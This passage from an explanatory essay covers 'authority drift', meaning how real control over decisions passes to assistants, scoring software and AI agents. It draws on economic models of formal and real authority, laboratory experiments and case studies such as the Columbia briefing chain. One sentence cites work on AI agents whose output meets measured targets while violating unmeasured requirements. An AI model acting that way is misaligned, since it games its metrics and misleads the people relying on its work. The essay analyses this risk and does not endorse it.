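# How decision authority drifts to intermediaries, human and automated

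## What it means for a decision to belong to someone

Decision authority is the power to settle a question on behalf of oneself or an organisation, such as whom to hire, which loan to grant, or how to vote a block of shares. Laws, contracts and job descriptions assign that power to particular people or offices, but other people and systems do much of the work of preparing the decision. Advisers sift the options, staff draft the papers, scoring systems rank the applicants, and AI agents now carry out whole tasks and ask for approval at the end. Sometimes this preparation leaves the person with the formal right very little to decide. Authority drift occurs when control over a decision slowly passes to whoever prepares it, although nobody entitled to hand it over chose to do so. Economists, psychologists and lawyers have each studied parts of it, usually under other names.

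At a hypothetical company that makes water pumps, the rules let the purchasing manager choose the suppliers of castings, seals and motors. A typical contract draws twelve bids, and at first the manager reads them all. As the workload grows, an assistant starts to shortlist four. The manager keeps asking which one the assistant would take, so after some months the assistant also marks the best of the four and drafts a paragraph of reasons. In the second year, the company buys software that collects and scores the bids, ranks one supplier first and fills in the purchase order, and the assistant moves to another department. Two years after the first shortlist, the manager signs whatever order the software prepares. The company's rules have not changed, and people there would still say that the purchasing manager chooses the suppliers.

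A decision right is a recognised entitlement to settle a particular question, even against other people's advice. The principal is the person or body to whom the decision formally belongs, which in the pump company is the purchasing manager. An intermediary is a person, firm or piece of software that stands between the principal and the decision by gathering, filtering, recommending, drafting or executing. The assistant was an intermediary, and so was the software that replaced him. These roles depend on the decision, so the same manager is an intermediary when she drafts the purchasing budget that the board will vote on.

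In delegation, someone who holds a decision right and is allowed to pass it on deliberately gives it to another person or system, in full or within limits. Inside a firm, delegation is weaker than this definition suggests. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Formal authority therefore stays at the top, and any power people hold lower down depends on an informal understanding that lasts while both sides find it worth keeping. The right to decide is thus distinct from effective control over the outcome. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the first formal authority and the second real authority.

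### Four steps of a decision

Breaking the decision into steps helps show where the purchasing manager's control went. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide the decision process into four steps to explain why large companies survive although the people who run them bear little of the financial result. Initiation is proposing ways to use resources and structure contracts. Ratification is choosing which proposals to carry out. Implementation is carrying them out. Monitoring is measuring the performance of the people involved and rewarding them accordingly. Because the same people usually initiate and implement, Fama and Jensen group those steps as "decision management". They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control".

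Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations whose managers do not bear the financial risk keep management and control in different hands. A manager who spends other people's money is more likely to stray from their interests if nobody else approves the spending or checks the results. Fama and Jensen also give a reason to delegate initiation. In a complex organisation, the relevant knowledge is spread among many people and is hard to transfer, so it is more efficient to let the people who have it make the proposals. In a small firm, where one or a few people know everything that matters, they expect the same people to manage, control and own. A purchasing manager who leaves the shortlist to an assistant who knows foundries well follows their theory, provided she still ratifies and monitors.

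| Step | At the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The manager invites bids and reads all twelve | The software collects, scores and ranks the bids |
| Ratification | The manager compares the bids and picks one | The manager signs the one order on the screen |
| Implementation | A clerk places the order | The software sends the order once the manager has signed |
| Monitoring | The manager tracks late deliveries and faults, and drops poor suppliers | The software rates the suppliers and feeds the ratings into the next ranking |

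The manager lost control of the decision when she signed for the single recommended supplier without opening the other bids. Ratification is a choice among proposals, and she had only one, with reasons from the same source that had selected it. The assistant had already made part of the decision when it turned away eight bidders on her behalf. How large a part depends on its grounds. Dropping bids that miss the published specification takes hardly any judgement, while dropping firms that seem unreliable takes a lot. But the manager still had the choice as long as she was considering four bids that differed in ways she could see and weigh.

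Monitoring lapsed later, and this mattered because the record of late deliveries was the manager's best chance of finding out that the choices had got worse. From then on one intermediary both managed and controlled the decision, the combination that Fama and Jensen's separation exists to prevent. Their argument applies only in part, because they had in mind people with interests of their own, and purchasing software has no salary or career to protect. But the problem remains that no second party checks the proposal.

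Assigning roles in writing does not prevent this drift. The consultancy Bain & Company developed a scheme called RAPID, which Bridgespan (2007), an advisory organisation for nonprofits, describes as highly effective. It separates recommending, giving input, approving, deciding and performing, and makes clear who has the authority to decide. But a RAPID chart would still list the same person as the decider even if that person copied the recommendation every time.

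A similar gap exists with AI agents. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them. By that definition, the pump company's software has limited autonomy, because a person has to sign every order. Yet the paper also counts interpreting and ranking information as a stage at which companies delegate authority, and it gives identifying supplier risk as an example. If the software marks a foundry as risky and nobody checks why, the foundry has in practice lost the contract, even though a person still signs the order.

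### When a shift counts as drift

Authority drift is the gradual move of real authority to an intermediary without the approval of anyone entitled to authorise it. The intermediary must have gained real control, so that a different proposal from it would have produced a different decision.

That last condition applies to the change as a whole. At the pump company, someone backed each step: the manager asked for the shortlist, and somebody in finance approved the money for the software. But no one considered whether a scoring formula should choose the company's suppliers. This is also why it matters that the change was gradual. Small steps can each pass as a convenience, but if the software had been able to place orders from the start, someone would have had to agree to that or object.

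The definition does not require harm. The software may well pick better suppliers than an overworked manager with twelve bids to read. Fama and Jensen's point about scattered knowledge gives some reason to expect an intermediary to often know more than the principal.

In open delegation, unlike in drift, someone with the right to transfer a decision does so on purpose. The pump company could, for example, adopt a rule that the software chooses the supplier for every order below a certain value. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift* recommends this kind of deliberate redesign, in which executives define when staff must act on an AI system's prompts and when they may override them. The article also quotes Michael Jensen, of Fama and Jensen, who called allocating decision rights "an extraordinarily difficult and controversial management task". If he was right, that would help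 explain why many organisations put the task off and let decision rights shift without anyone deciding that they should.

Usurpation in its plain form is a seizure, as when the assistant forges the manager's signature or hides eleven of the bids. The boundary between usurpation and drift blurs if he acts gradually. An assistant who shades the shortlist a little further each month, until his favourites always win, meets all the conditions for drift, and the manager is in the same position as if the shading had been unintentional. The remedy will differ, though, depending on whether the assistant is scheming or acting from habit.

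Ordinary influence leaves control where it was. A supplier's sales representative may change the manager's mind with a good argument about how long a seal lasts, but the manager is still the one who judged the argument good. Trusting advice is harder to distinguish from ceding control. In his 1946 essay *The Proverbs of Administration*, Herbert Simon wrote that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another's decision guide his behaviour "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits". The test works equally well for a superior who signs what a subordinate proposes. A manager who believes her assistant's report that a foundry delivers late, and weighs this against the foundry's low price, is exercising her own judgement on someone else's information. If she would sign for whichever foundry he named, she has accepted his authority. Most real cases fall somewhere between, since people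 read some reports closely and approve others with little scrutiny.

### The name, and a case from 2026

The phrase "decision authority drift" comes from recent trade writing. Keith Townsend, a technology consultant who runs the advisory firm The CTO Advisor, used it in a December 2025 governance framework and as the title of an April 2026 case study, which also appears in Townsend's manual *4+1* (2026). The case study describes Townsend's own writing routine, in which an AI model was meant to test ideas and help with early structure while Townsend kept control of voice, tone and narrative. Then a new version of the model wrote much better prose. Drafts began to arrive finished, and Townsend let a growing share of them through almost unchanged. Townsend had never chosen to give the model control of the finished text, and neither the workflow nor any written policy had changed. Output rose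 and readers' engagement fell, which Townsend took as a sign that control had shifted. To fix this, Townsend marked AI drafts as intermediate material and limited the model's role in the final text.

The case fits the definition well, but it is one person's account of one workflow, it includes no figures, and it appears in a book that promotes the framework the case illustrates. Readers can lose interest for other reasons. Townsend also uses the phrase more loosely, for any decay in how authority is assigned as staff change, systems evolve and informal assumptions replace explicit rules, whether or not an intermediary gains by it.

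Townsend's companion paper, *Auditable Authority*, traces a slide from "the AI helps me do my job" to the AI doing the job while a person reviews it, and then to the person merely approving it. Townsend attributes this slide to good work, because each improvement in quality removes a reason to intervene. The purchasing example follows the same path, and its first year involved no AI.

Other writers describe the same gap in different terms. Tony Bader, an executive at a technology company, calls it the "autonomy paradox" in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). Bader's examples include a procurement director who approves from a ranked list of suppliers. Bader argues that a signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the choice. In the older literatures, Baker and colleagues write about informal authority, psychologists study automation bias (following an automated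 recommendation instead of checking other information), and courts have their own tests for whose decision it was.

### Hard cases

Suppose the purchasing manager knows that the software picks the suppliers and is happy with that. If she is allowed to delegate the choice and has decided to, authority is no longer drifting, because she has delegated it, even if nothing is written down. But she may not have the right to delegate it. If the board gave her the choice because it wanted a person to weigh the bids, only the board can release her from it. She may also be content without having decided anything. If good output removes the reason to intervene, as Townsend argues, a manager may be content simply because the question never came up. A fair test is whether she can name what she has handed over, for which orders, and what would make her take it back.

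It is harder to tell whether a decision belongs to a manager who could overrule the software but never does. Her power to overrule does not settle the question, because on Baker and colleagues' premise every boss always has it. Nor does her unbroken record of approvals, which could have come about in two ways. The assistant may have learned long ago which suppliers she would refuse and stopped proposing them, and whoever set up the software may have built in the same preferences. In that case her judgement shapes every proposal in advance, and she controls the outcome without ever refusing one. Or she may have stopped reading the proposals. The records would look the same in both cases, so the difference is in how she would respond to a bad proposal. This is a matter of degree, since a manager may still reject an absurd supplier but let a mediocre one through, in which case she has kept control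 only over the extreme cases.

An intermediary can also decide without knowing it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests, as a research question rather than a finding, that delegation and organisational rules can give authority to a machine's outputs even though the machine has no human understanding of its role. The definition of drift does not require this understanding, and people can lack it too. Imagine that the assistant believes the manager reads all four shortlisted bids, while she believes he has already checked them. He lists them from cheapest to most expensive because the spreadsheet was already sorted that way, and she approves the first one. Both would sincerely deny having chosen the supplier, but the contract goes to the cheapest firm on the list, although nobody at the company decided that price should determine the choice.

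## Formal authority and real authority

A manager who signs nearly every order that reaches her may be neglecting her job or making sensible use of limited time. In a model Aghion and Tirole published in 1997, she is making sensible use of her time. She keeps the formal right to decide throughout and acts in her own interest, yet someone else makes a large share of the decisions. The strongest economic case for leaving authority drift alone starts from this model, so its assumptions matter as much as its result.

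### Why an uninformed principal approves

The model has two parties, here the pump company's purchasing manager and her assistant. They can choose one of at least three projects, or none, and at first all the projects look the same to both of them. One project, say a contract with a particular foundry, would bring the manager her highest profit, B. One project, perhaps a different one, would bring the assistant his highest private benefit, b, because it means less work for him or looks good on his record. For each of them, at least one project is so bad that doing nothing is better than picking at random.

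The manager and the assistant then each try to find out what every project is worth. The manager succeeds with probability E and the assistant with probability e, and whoever fails learns nothing. The effort required is g_P(E) for the manager and g_A(e) for the assistant, and both rise more and more steeply as the probability of success approaches 1.

Congruence, written α, measures how well the assistant's favourite foundry also serves the manager. It is above 0 and at most 1, and his favourite is worth αB to her on average. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the same foundry is best for both of them, so her favourite is worth αb to him on average.

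If the manager knows the projects, she picks her favourite and gains B, whatever the assistant proposed. If only the assistant knows, he proposes his own favourite. If neither knows, they choose nothing and gain nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1−E)eαB − g_P(E)

The middle term covers the orders she signs on the assistant's word. She cannot tell whether his proposal is also her favourite, but she knows it is worth αB to her on average. She approves it because rejecting it would bring her nothing and choosing another foundry blindly could bring a heavy loss. This happens with probability (1−E)e, which Carbonara (1999) uses in *The Optimal Allocation of Power in Organizations* to measure the subordinate's real authority.

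She can make her approval conditional. Suppose one of the foundries would lose the company money, and she can check the assistant's evidence. She can then refuse to sign until he shows that he has not picked that foundry. Aghion and Tirole discuss this case only in a footnote, but it is useful in practice because a principal who cannot identify the best option may still be able to rule out the worst.

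### How each side's effort depends on the other's

The manager looks into the bids until a slightly better chance of knowing costs as much as it brings. Setting the derivative of her payoff to zero gives

B(1−αe) = g_P'(E)

Knowing gives her B, but without looking she would still receive αB with probability e by approving the assistant's proposal. Her gain from looking is therefore B − eαB, which shrinks as the assistant becomes better informed (higher e) and as his interests come closer to hers (higher α).

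The assistant's payoff is Eαb + (1−E)eb − g_A(e), and the same step gives

(1−E)b = g_A'(e)

A subordinate's knowledge benefits him only when his superior lacks it, since otherwise she overrules him. So the more effort she puts into learning about a decision, the less reason he has to learn about it himself.

The two responses reinforce each other. If the assistant gets better at judging foundries, the manager looks less. He then gets his way more often, which gives him reason to learn still more, and she looks less again. The adjustments converge as long as each is smaller than the one before, which Aghion and Tirole ensure by assuming that αbB is less than the product of g_P''(E) and g_A''(e), the rates at which the two marginal costs rise.

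In this model, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and closer checking discourages the subordinate from looking for it. By contrast, closer checking improves the subordinate's behavior in ordinary supervision, where both sides already know what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement.

### A worked example

Let B and b both equal 1, let α be 0.8, and let the manager's marginal cost of looking be 1.25E. Let the assistant's response be e = k(1−E), where a higher k means that he finds things out more easily. These formulas assume quadratic costs, a simplification that makes both responses straight lines. Aghion and Tirole instead assume that marginal cost rises without limit as the probability of finding out approaches 1. With quadratic costs it stays finite, so the formulas hold only while E and e are both below 1.

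The manager's response is then E = 0.8(1−0.8e), and solving the two equations together gives the first two rows below.

| Case | Manager knows (E) | Assistant knows (e) | Share the assistant decides | Manager's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.9, α = 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 20% | 0.51 |
| k = 1.1, α = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 50% | 0.66 |
| k = 1.1, α = 0.3, but she believes 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 50% | 0.41 |
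| k = 1.1, α = 0.3, and she knows it | 0.73 | 0.30 | 8% | 0.42 |

A modest improvement in the assistant's ability raises his share of the decisions from about 20% to about 50%. Most of the increase comes from feedback, as the manager looks less and the assistant responds. If she kept looking as much as before, his chance of knowing would rise only from 0.42 to 0.52, and his share only to 24%. The improvement also raises her net payoff from about 0.51 to about 0.66.

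In the third row, the same manager trusts an assistant whose interests match hers much less than she thinks. She behaves exactly as in the second row and gets about 0.41. The fourth row shows that she would have got only about 0.42 if she had known the truth, so nearly all the loss comes from the assistant's different interests rather than from her mistake. Correcting her belief helps so little because, once she starts checking him, he stops finding things out, and she has to gather the information herself.

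### The model in the laboratory

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned the model into a card game for students in Zurich. In each of ten rounds, a principal and an agent were shown 35 cards face down. One card was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and the other 33 paid nothing. A 36th card lay face up and paid both players a small sum. Each player bought a chance of seeing all the cards, and higher chances cost more. The agent could then recommend a card, and the principal chose one unless, at the start of the round, she had given the agent the right to choose.

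Principals who had seen the cards always took their own favourite. Those who had not seen them followed the recommendation 94.1% of the time, very close to the model's prediction. But principals handed over the right to decide less often than the model predicts. In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite was worth 35 points to the principal and the principal's own was worth 40, so principals stood to gain by delegating every time. They did so in only 36% of rounds in one version and 43% in the other, although those who delegated earned 30% and 45% more. Players who held the right also paid to look at more cards than the model predicts, and players without it paid to look at fewer. Principals were less likely to delegate in the round after an agent overruled them, from which Fehr and colleagues infer that people dislike being overruled for reasons other than money.

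These results count against the idea that people give up control as soon as it becomes convenient. Principals kept the right to decide even when it cost them money, and they searched harder than their earnings justified. But they had a randomly chosen partner in each round, so they could not come to rely on one particular agent, and ten rounds is a short time. When Fehr and colleagues ran 50 rounds with stronger incentives to delegate, the delegation rate rose for about the first half and then levelled off at 57%.

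### What gives a subordinate more real authority

Aghion and Tirole then ask what increases a subordinate's real authority when formal authority stays where it is. The plainest cause is overload. A manager's time is limited, so each new subordinate makes it harder for her to look at the others' work. She knows less about each of them, and they show more initiative. Oddly, the model also implies that the best number of subordinates is always larger than it would be if their behaviour did not depend on it. Being too busy makes a manager's promise not to interfere believable, whereas promising to spend the time playing golf would not, because she could always cancel the game and supervise.

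Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the manager can investigate only after the assistant has made his proposal, and every day of delay is a day without the product. For each day she waits, she loses what his proposal would have earned that day, but she may discover something better, which is worth more the longer the product has left to run. If α is 0.8 and her daily chance of finding out starts at 20%, then, ignoring interest, she should approve without checking if the product will last 20 days or less. If it will last longer, she should investigate for a while, then approve if she still hasn't found out.

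A principal may also let a proposal stand even though she knows of a better option, because she wants a reputation for leaving people alone. Overruling it would discourage everyone who works for her later. Aghion and Tirole sketch this case without modelling it formally. They expect a patient principal with enough subordinates to step in only when a proposal would cause her an actual loss. They distinguish this forbearance from rubber-stamping, in which she approves a proposal because she doesn't know of a better option.

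Having several superiors often helps the subordinate too. If a number of partners share the profit equally, each has less to gain from looking and hopes that another will do it. With quadratic costs, the subordinate's real authority grows as partners join. It can fall if the cost of looking stays low up to a point and then rises sharply, because a second partner looking then adds a lot. The effect is harder to predict when the superiors want different things. Any of them may veto the proposal, but a clever subordinate can also play them off against each other.

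A bonus for profitable choices also makes the subordinate work harder at finding them, and it gives the principal less reason to look for them herself, because the bonus comes out of her gain. Aghion and Tirole cite an account of General Electric in the 1980s, where head office gave the mature businesses budgets and bonuses but little attention, while it was closely involved in high-technology businesses whose results were harder to measure.

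A company can create any of these conditions without meaning to move authority, as the pump company did when it gave the purchasing manager more contracts to place.

### Decision rights on loan

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate decides because his superior does not know enough to overrule him. Baker and colleagues study superiors who may know enough but still do not overrule him. They treat the subordinate's decision rights as a loan that the superior can take back.

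The boss could take back the decisions she has delegated, but she has an interest in keeping her promise not to. In a simplified model, suppose that overruling her assistant today would gain her an amount D, but that he would then stop believing he had any say. Let V be what his initiative is worth to her each year, and r the yearly interest rate. She keeps her promise as long as D is no greater than V/r. A single proposal that she would gain more than this by blocking can therefore end an arrangement that has worked for years. The promise is easier to keep when she cannot see how a proposal would harm her, because she is then not tempted to block it.

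There is little in either account about how the balance changes over time. Carbonara extends the Aghion and Tirole model to many periods, with a subordinate who gets better at the job by doing it. Early in his career, his effort will benefit him for years, so he works hard even if he has little authority. As he nears the end of his career, that motive weakens, and the principal has to give him more decisions to keep him working. Delegation therefore grows with experience, but not because the principal learns to trust him, since both know his ability from the start. In some cases it shrinks instead, because an older subordinate whose interests closely match the principal's may prefer to let the principal gather the information.

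In *The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014), an owner cannot pay her employee for good decisions, so she rewards him by promising him more control later. In each period she either chooses a safe project herself or lets him choose. He has a favourite project, and sometimes one that is better for her is also available. Only he can see when it is, so if he picks his favourite, she cannot tell whether he had an alternative. The best she can do is keep a running account of his choices. If he has picked her project often enough, she eventually lets him decide permanently. If he has not, she permanently takes back the decision or ends the relationship. Either way she stops making use of what he knows, and the firm's performance declines.

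Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) illustrates the model with the Sears mail-order catalogue. The catalogue had once brought in a huge part of the retailer's revenue, and the division that ran it had gained power every year. By the early 1990s the catalogue was losing a great deal of money and analysts had been calling for change for years, but the company's leaders could no longer overrule the division. The story fits the model but doesn't test it, since a division can also become entrenched by lobbying or because nobody wants to close it. The model does give a reason not to treat a bad outcome as proof that the original arrangement was a mistake. *Power dynamics in organizations* (2017), a later paper by Li and colleagues, concludes that power can become entrenched even when it has been managed optimally. The later losses may result from the same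 arrangement that led to good decisions earlier.

That defence applies only if someone with the right to make a promise made one, and the promise motivated the person who received it. It may cover the assistant at the pump company, but it does not cover the software that replaced him, because the prospect of choosing more suppliers next year does not motivate the software to work harder.

### Is drift just efficient delegation?

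The argument in favour of this shift is that the manager looks less because looking has become less valuable to her. She can still overrule any proposal, and she can look more if the results disappoint her. In the worked example, her payoff rises by more than a quarter while her share of the decisions falls. Nobody needs to authorise the shift, because the manager is the only person who could object and she has chosen it with each order.

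Even within the model, this proves less than it seems to. An assistant whose manager rarely overrules him still knows that she might, so he makes less effort. With k at 0.9 and α at 0.8, giving him the formal right to decide would raise the manager's payoff from 0.51 to 0.63, because he would then know the answer 76% of the time instead of 42%. With α at 0.3, it would cut her payoff from 0.42 to 0.27. A manager who considered the question openly would have good reason to delegate in the first case and keep the decision in the second, but if control drifts, she never considers it.

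The argument also assumes that she knows α. In the worked example, a mistaken α barely reduced her payoff, but this depends on two features of the model. One is that the assistant makes less effort when she checks him. If he stayed as well informed as before, which is closer to how purchasing software behaves, a manager who knew that α was 0.3 could look more and get 0.46 instead of 0.41. The other is that proposals that don't suit her do no harm on average. If the typical proposal left her 0.2 worse off while she still believed that α was 0.8, her payoff would be 0.16, well below the 0.40 she could get by working alone.

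She could find out the true α by comparing his proposals with her own choices in cases where both know the answer. In the example, these cases make up 22% of the total at first and 24% after he improves, so the drift alone need not stop her from making the comparison. But the comparison covers only past proposals, and congruence can change later, for instance when a software supplier revises its scoring formula.

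Whether to delegate depends more on congruence, or how closely the two sides' preferences match, than on who knows more. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the idea of real authority to AI systems that draw up managers' options, cites the economist Wouter Dessein's finding that delegation is efficient only when those preferences are close enough. In the model of *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024), a principal can lose by delegating to a better-informed agent. But his better information never hurts her if she chooses optimally each time whether to delegate. When authority drifts, that condition tends to fail because no one reconsiders the delegation.

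A principal who knows little about the circumstances can still set rules for an agent instead of approving whatever the agent proposes. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers an agent who always wants a higher figure than the principal does, such as a department asking for a budget. The principal knows the range of possible circumstances but not how likely each one is. Among fixed rules, her choice is essentially between full discretion and none. She does better by setting a default and allowing departures from it at random. The main results hold when she is also unsure how far the agent's wishes differ from hers.

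The model also assumes that the person who decides how much to look bears all the consequences. A purchasing manager usually bears only some of them. Suppose she feels half of every gain but bears the full cost of looking, and k is 0.9. At an α of 0.8, the combined payoff to her and the company rises from 0.51 to 0.65, because her neglect gives the assistant room to work. At an α of 0.3, it falls from 0.42 to 0.38. Careless approval can therefore help a company whose assistant is loyal and capable, but hurt one whose assistant has other aims.

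The principal does not count losses to outsiders. A lender that rejects sound applicants because of a faulty score loses a little interest, while the applicants may lose a house. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that a firm can rationally deploy AI agents unchecked even when their output meets the measured targets but violates requirements that nobody measured. In such cases the drift of authority may be efficient for the principal and still harm outsiders.

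The last assumption is that the manager can start looking again as easily as before. Several things can make it harder. Skill fades with disuse, and Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how reliance on AI can then settle at a point where the user has little skill left. The intermediary may also hold information that would make her search easier. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate wants to share it only if he expects to gain more from her choosing than from choosing himself, which in the simplest version means that α must be greater than e. A well-informed assistant whose interests differ from hers would therefore prefer to withhold it.

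Reversing a decision already under way also costs money. In another variant of the Aghion and Tirole model, the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal can pay to stop him afterwards. She then intervenes only when a great deal is at stake and accepts smaller losses.

The worked example shows how much the difficulty of looking matters. Suppose that the manager has trusted her assistant for two years, that looking is now twice as hard for her as it used to be, and that she learns α is 0.3 when she had believed it was 0.8. If looking were still as easy as before, she would go from knowing the answer in 32% of cases to knowing it in 73%. Now that it is twice as hard, her best response is to know it in 31%. Although she has learned that the assistant does not serve her interests and she still has the right to overrule him, she no longer has reason to look any harder than she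 did when she trusted him.

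## How those who summarise and draft come to decide

A manager who no longer reads the bids usually reads someone else's summary of them. She can hardly avoid this, for a reason Herbert Simon gave in a 1971 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015): "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." The wording of the summary can determine her decision, whereas in the models of the previous section an assistant either knows the best project or doesn't, and the wording of his report has no effect.

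### Uncertainty absorption

Suppose the assistant rings five customers of a foundry. Three complain of late deliveries, one is content and one doesn't answer. He writes "deliveries unreliable" on the manager's summary. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call this uncertainty absorption, which means drawing conclusions from evidence and passing on the conclusions instead of the evidence. The manager can't check the assistant's conclusion, because the summary doesn't include how many customers he rang or what they said. She can still disbelieve it, but only by judging the assistant himself. He therefore gains influence over her decision, and his influence extends further when her own boss reads her summary of his summary.

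March and Simon thought that large organisations could not do without uncertainty absorption, because information enters at particular points, such as the sales desk or the factory floor, and people elsewhere cannot see it directly. A company may even make one department's estimate official, so that production and finance plan on the same sales forecast whether or not they believe it. March and Simon also expected people close to the source, often of low rank, to absorb more uncertainty when the evidence is complicated and the organisation has no ready vocabulary for it.

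A later study, *Uncertainty, Social Location and Influence in Decision Making*, compared formal rank with informal communication roles. Intermediaries who brought in information from outside had more influence when the task was more uncertain, while senior managers had influence across tasks.

### One analysis on its way up

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia left an unusually full record of what happens to an analysis as it is passed up to managers. In January 2003, 81 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which had been calibrated on debris of about three cubic inches. The team believed the foam was 640 times larger than that; investigators later put the figure at 400. According to the investigators' account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, Crater predicted a hole deeper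 than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted that result because the model had overestimated the damage from small pieces and did not account for the tiles' denser lower layer.

They presented their findings early on 24 January. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, reported the findings to the mission management team, led by Linda Ham.

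| Stage | What people passed on | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers to McCormack | The analysis shows no danger to the flight, but nobody knows where the foam hit, and the model is far outside its tested range | Most of the doubts about the wing's leading edge |
| McCormack to the management team | Tile damage may be significant, no burn-through is expected, and size, place and angle are uncertain | The charts, and the model's tested range |
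| Ham, restating it to the meeting | No danger to the flight, only repairs after landing | The uncertainty |
| Official minutes | Nothing about the foam | The whole subject |

Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had entered through a hole in the leading edge.

Each version followed reasonably from the one before, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows that summarising was only part of the problem. On 22 January Ham had stopped a request for military pictures of the wing after asking several colleagues, but not the engineers doing the analysis, whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. Those engineers then learned they would have to show a "mandatory need", which they couldn't do without the pictures. Managers had also declared the strike harmless a week before the briefing, when no analysis existed.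 Dunbar and Garud, in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning*, add that the event was hard to classify at the time because people were judging it by two criteria, safety and the schedule.

The managers might have made the same decision even if they had seen every chart, since the engineers had found no proof of danger. But a manager who heard that the model had never been tested on anything near this size would have had an obvious reason to question its results. Even the engineers' slide made this point easy to miss. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that the size difference appeared only at the bottom, under a title that described the test data as conservative.

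### Deciding without the right to decide

An intermediary can absorb uncertainty without meaning to steer anyone. The same position also allows deliberate steering in at least four ways.

An intermediary can select what the principal sees. The US Supreme Court receives several thousand petitions a year and hears a few dozen. Most of the justices share a pool of law clerks, and one clerk from the pool reads each petition, summarises it and recommends whether to take the case. The justices vote, but for most petitions they rely mainly on the clerk's memo. Critics of the pool argue that a clerk risks more embarrassment by recommending an unsuitable case than by recommending against a good one. If so, the clerks' caution affects which questions the court answers.

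Limiting the options works even on a principal who knows all the facts. In *White House Years* (1979), Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, described how officials put the option they want between two that nobody could accept, such as nuclear war and surrender. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much a proposer can gain when voters can only accept or reject a proposal. Suppose the deciding voter wants a school budget of 100, and rejecting the proposal means a budget of 60. The voter minds being 40 over as much as being 40 under, so the school board can get almost 140. If rejection meant a budget of 80, the board could get only 120.

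Whoever writes the first draft decides any point that nobody later reopens. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared bills in US state legislatures with model bills written by companies and advocacy groups. Over eight years, legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from the models, and more than 2,100 became law. Copying alone does not prove that the drafters decided what these laws said, since some legislators presumably wanted such a law and used the model to save work. Others may have agreed with a bill's aim without considering details such as its exemptions, which left those details to the drafters.

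Timing can leave a principal with a vote but no chance to use it well. On 21 December 2020, US congressional leaders released a spending bill of 5,593 pages, and both chambers passed it that night. Members could vote against it, but doing so meant delaying pandemic relief and risking a government shutdown. The order of business also matters. About 25 minutes before McCormack presented the analysis at the Columbia meeting, an official mentioned that the crew had heard there were "no concerns" about the foam.

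### Why superiors don't take the work back

Principals could stop this by doing the preparatory work themselves, but David Mechanic's *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962) explained why they often can't. Drawing on other people's fieldwork, Mechanic argued that low-ranking staff gain power by controlling access to the information, people and equipment that their superiors need. In a state mental hospital studied by Thomas Scheff, ward physicians stayed only briefly and had heavy administrative loads, so attendants took over some of their duties in return for a say in decisions about patients. When a physician broke this bargain, the attendants withheld information and stopped shielding the physician from patients' demands. They were able to block a reform of the hospital. Mechanic also expected subordinates to gain power over whatever tasks their superiors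 put least effort into, which is close to what Aghion and Tirole derived 35 years later.

Michel Crozier's *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) describes French state tobacco factories where rules governed almost everything, including who got which job. Machine breakdowns were the one important exception, and only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. These workers wrote no summaries and explained nothing to the operators, and the blueprints and repair instructions had disappeared from the plants. Supervisors could not judge whether a repair needed an hour or a day, so in practice the maintenance workers decided how long it would take. Their power rested on this uncertainty, which they had good reason to preserve, and a principal could not have reduced it merely by asking for better reports.

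In *The Politics of Organizational Decision-Making* (1973), Andrew Pettigrew describes watching a British company choose a new computer. The board had the authority to decide, but a manager whom Pettigrew calls Jim Kenny stood between the directors and both the technical staff and the computer makers. Kenny's subordinates preferred other machines. The information that reached the board through Kenny favoured Kenny's own choice and dwelt on the faults of its rivals, and the board bought the machine Kenny wanted. But the directors also trusted Kenny more than the specialists, so this single case can't show how much of the outcome was due to the filtering and how much to Kenny's good reputation.

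*Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (Barley, 1986) compares two Massachusetts hospitals that installed identical CT scanners. Stephen Barley observed both radiology departments for about a year and recorded who made the routine decisions about each scan. One hospital had hired technologists who already knew the equipment, while most of its radiologists did not. The radiologists were embarrassed to take instruction from people they formally outranked and withdrew to their offices. The technologists soon ran the scans largely on their own. At the other hospital, the radiologists knew more than the technologists at the start. They gave orders, sometimes took over the controls, and kept a much larger share of the decisions, although their share shrank over time too.

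Two hospitals are a small sample, and they differed in more than their staff's experience. But their machines were the same, so the machine alone cannot explain who ended up deciding. According to Barley, much depended on who understood the machine in the first weeks. At the pump company, much would likewise depend on whether the manager learned how the purchasing software scored bids in the months after it arrived.

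### What discounting can correct

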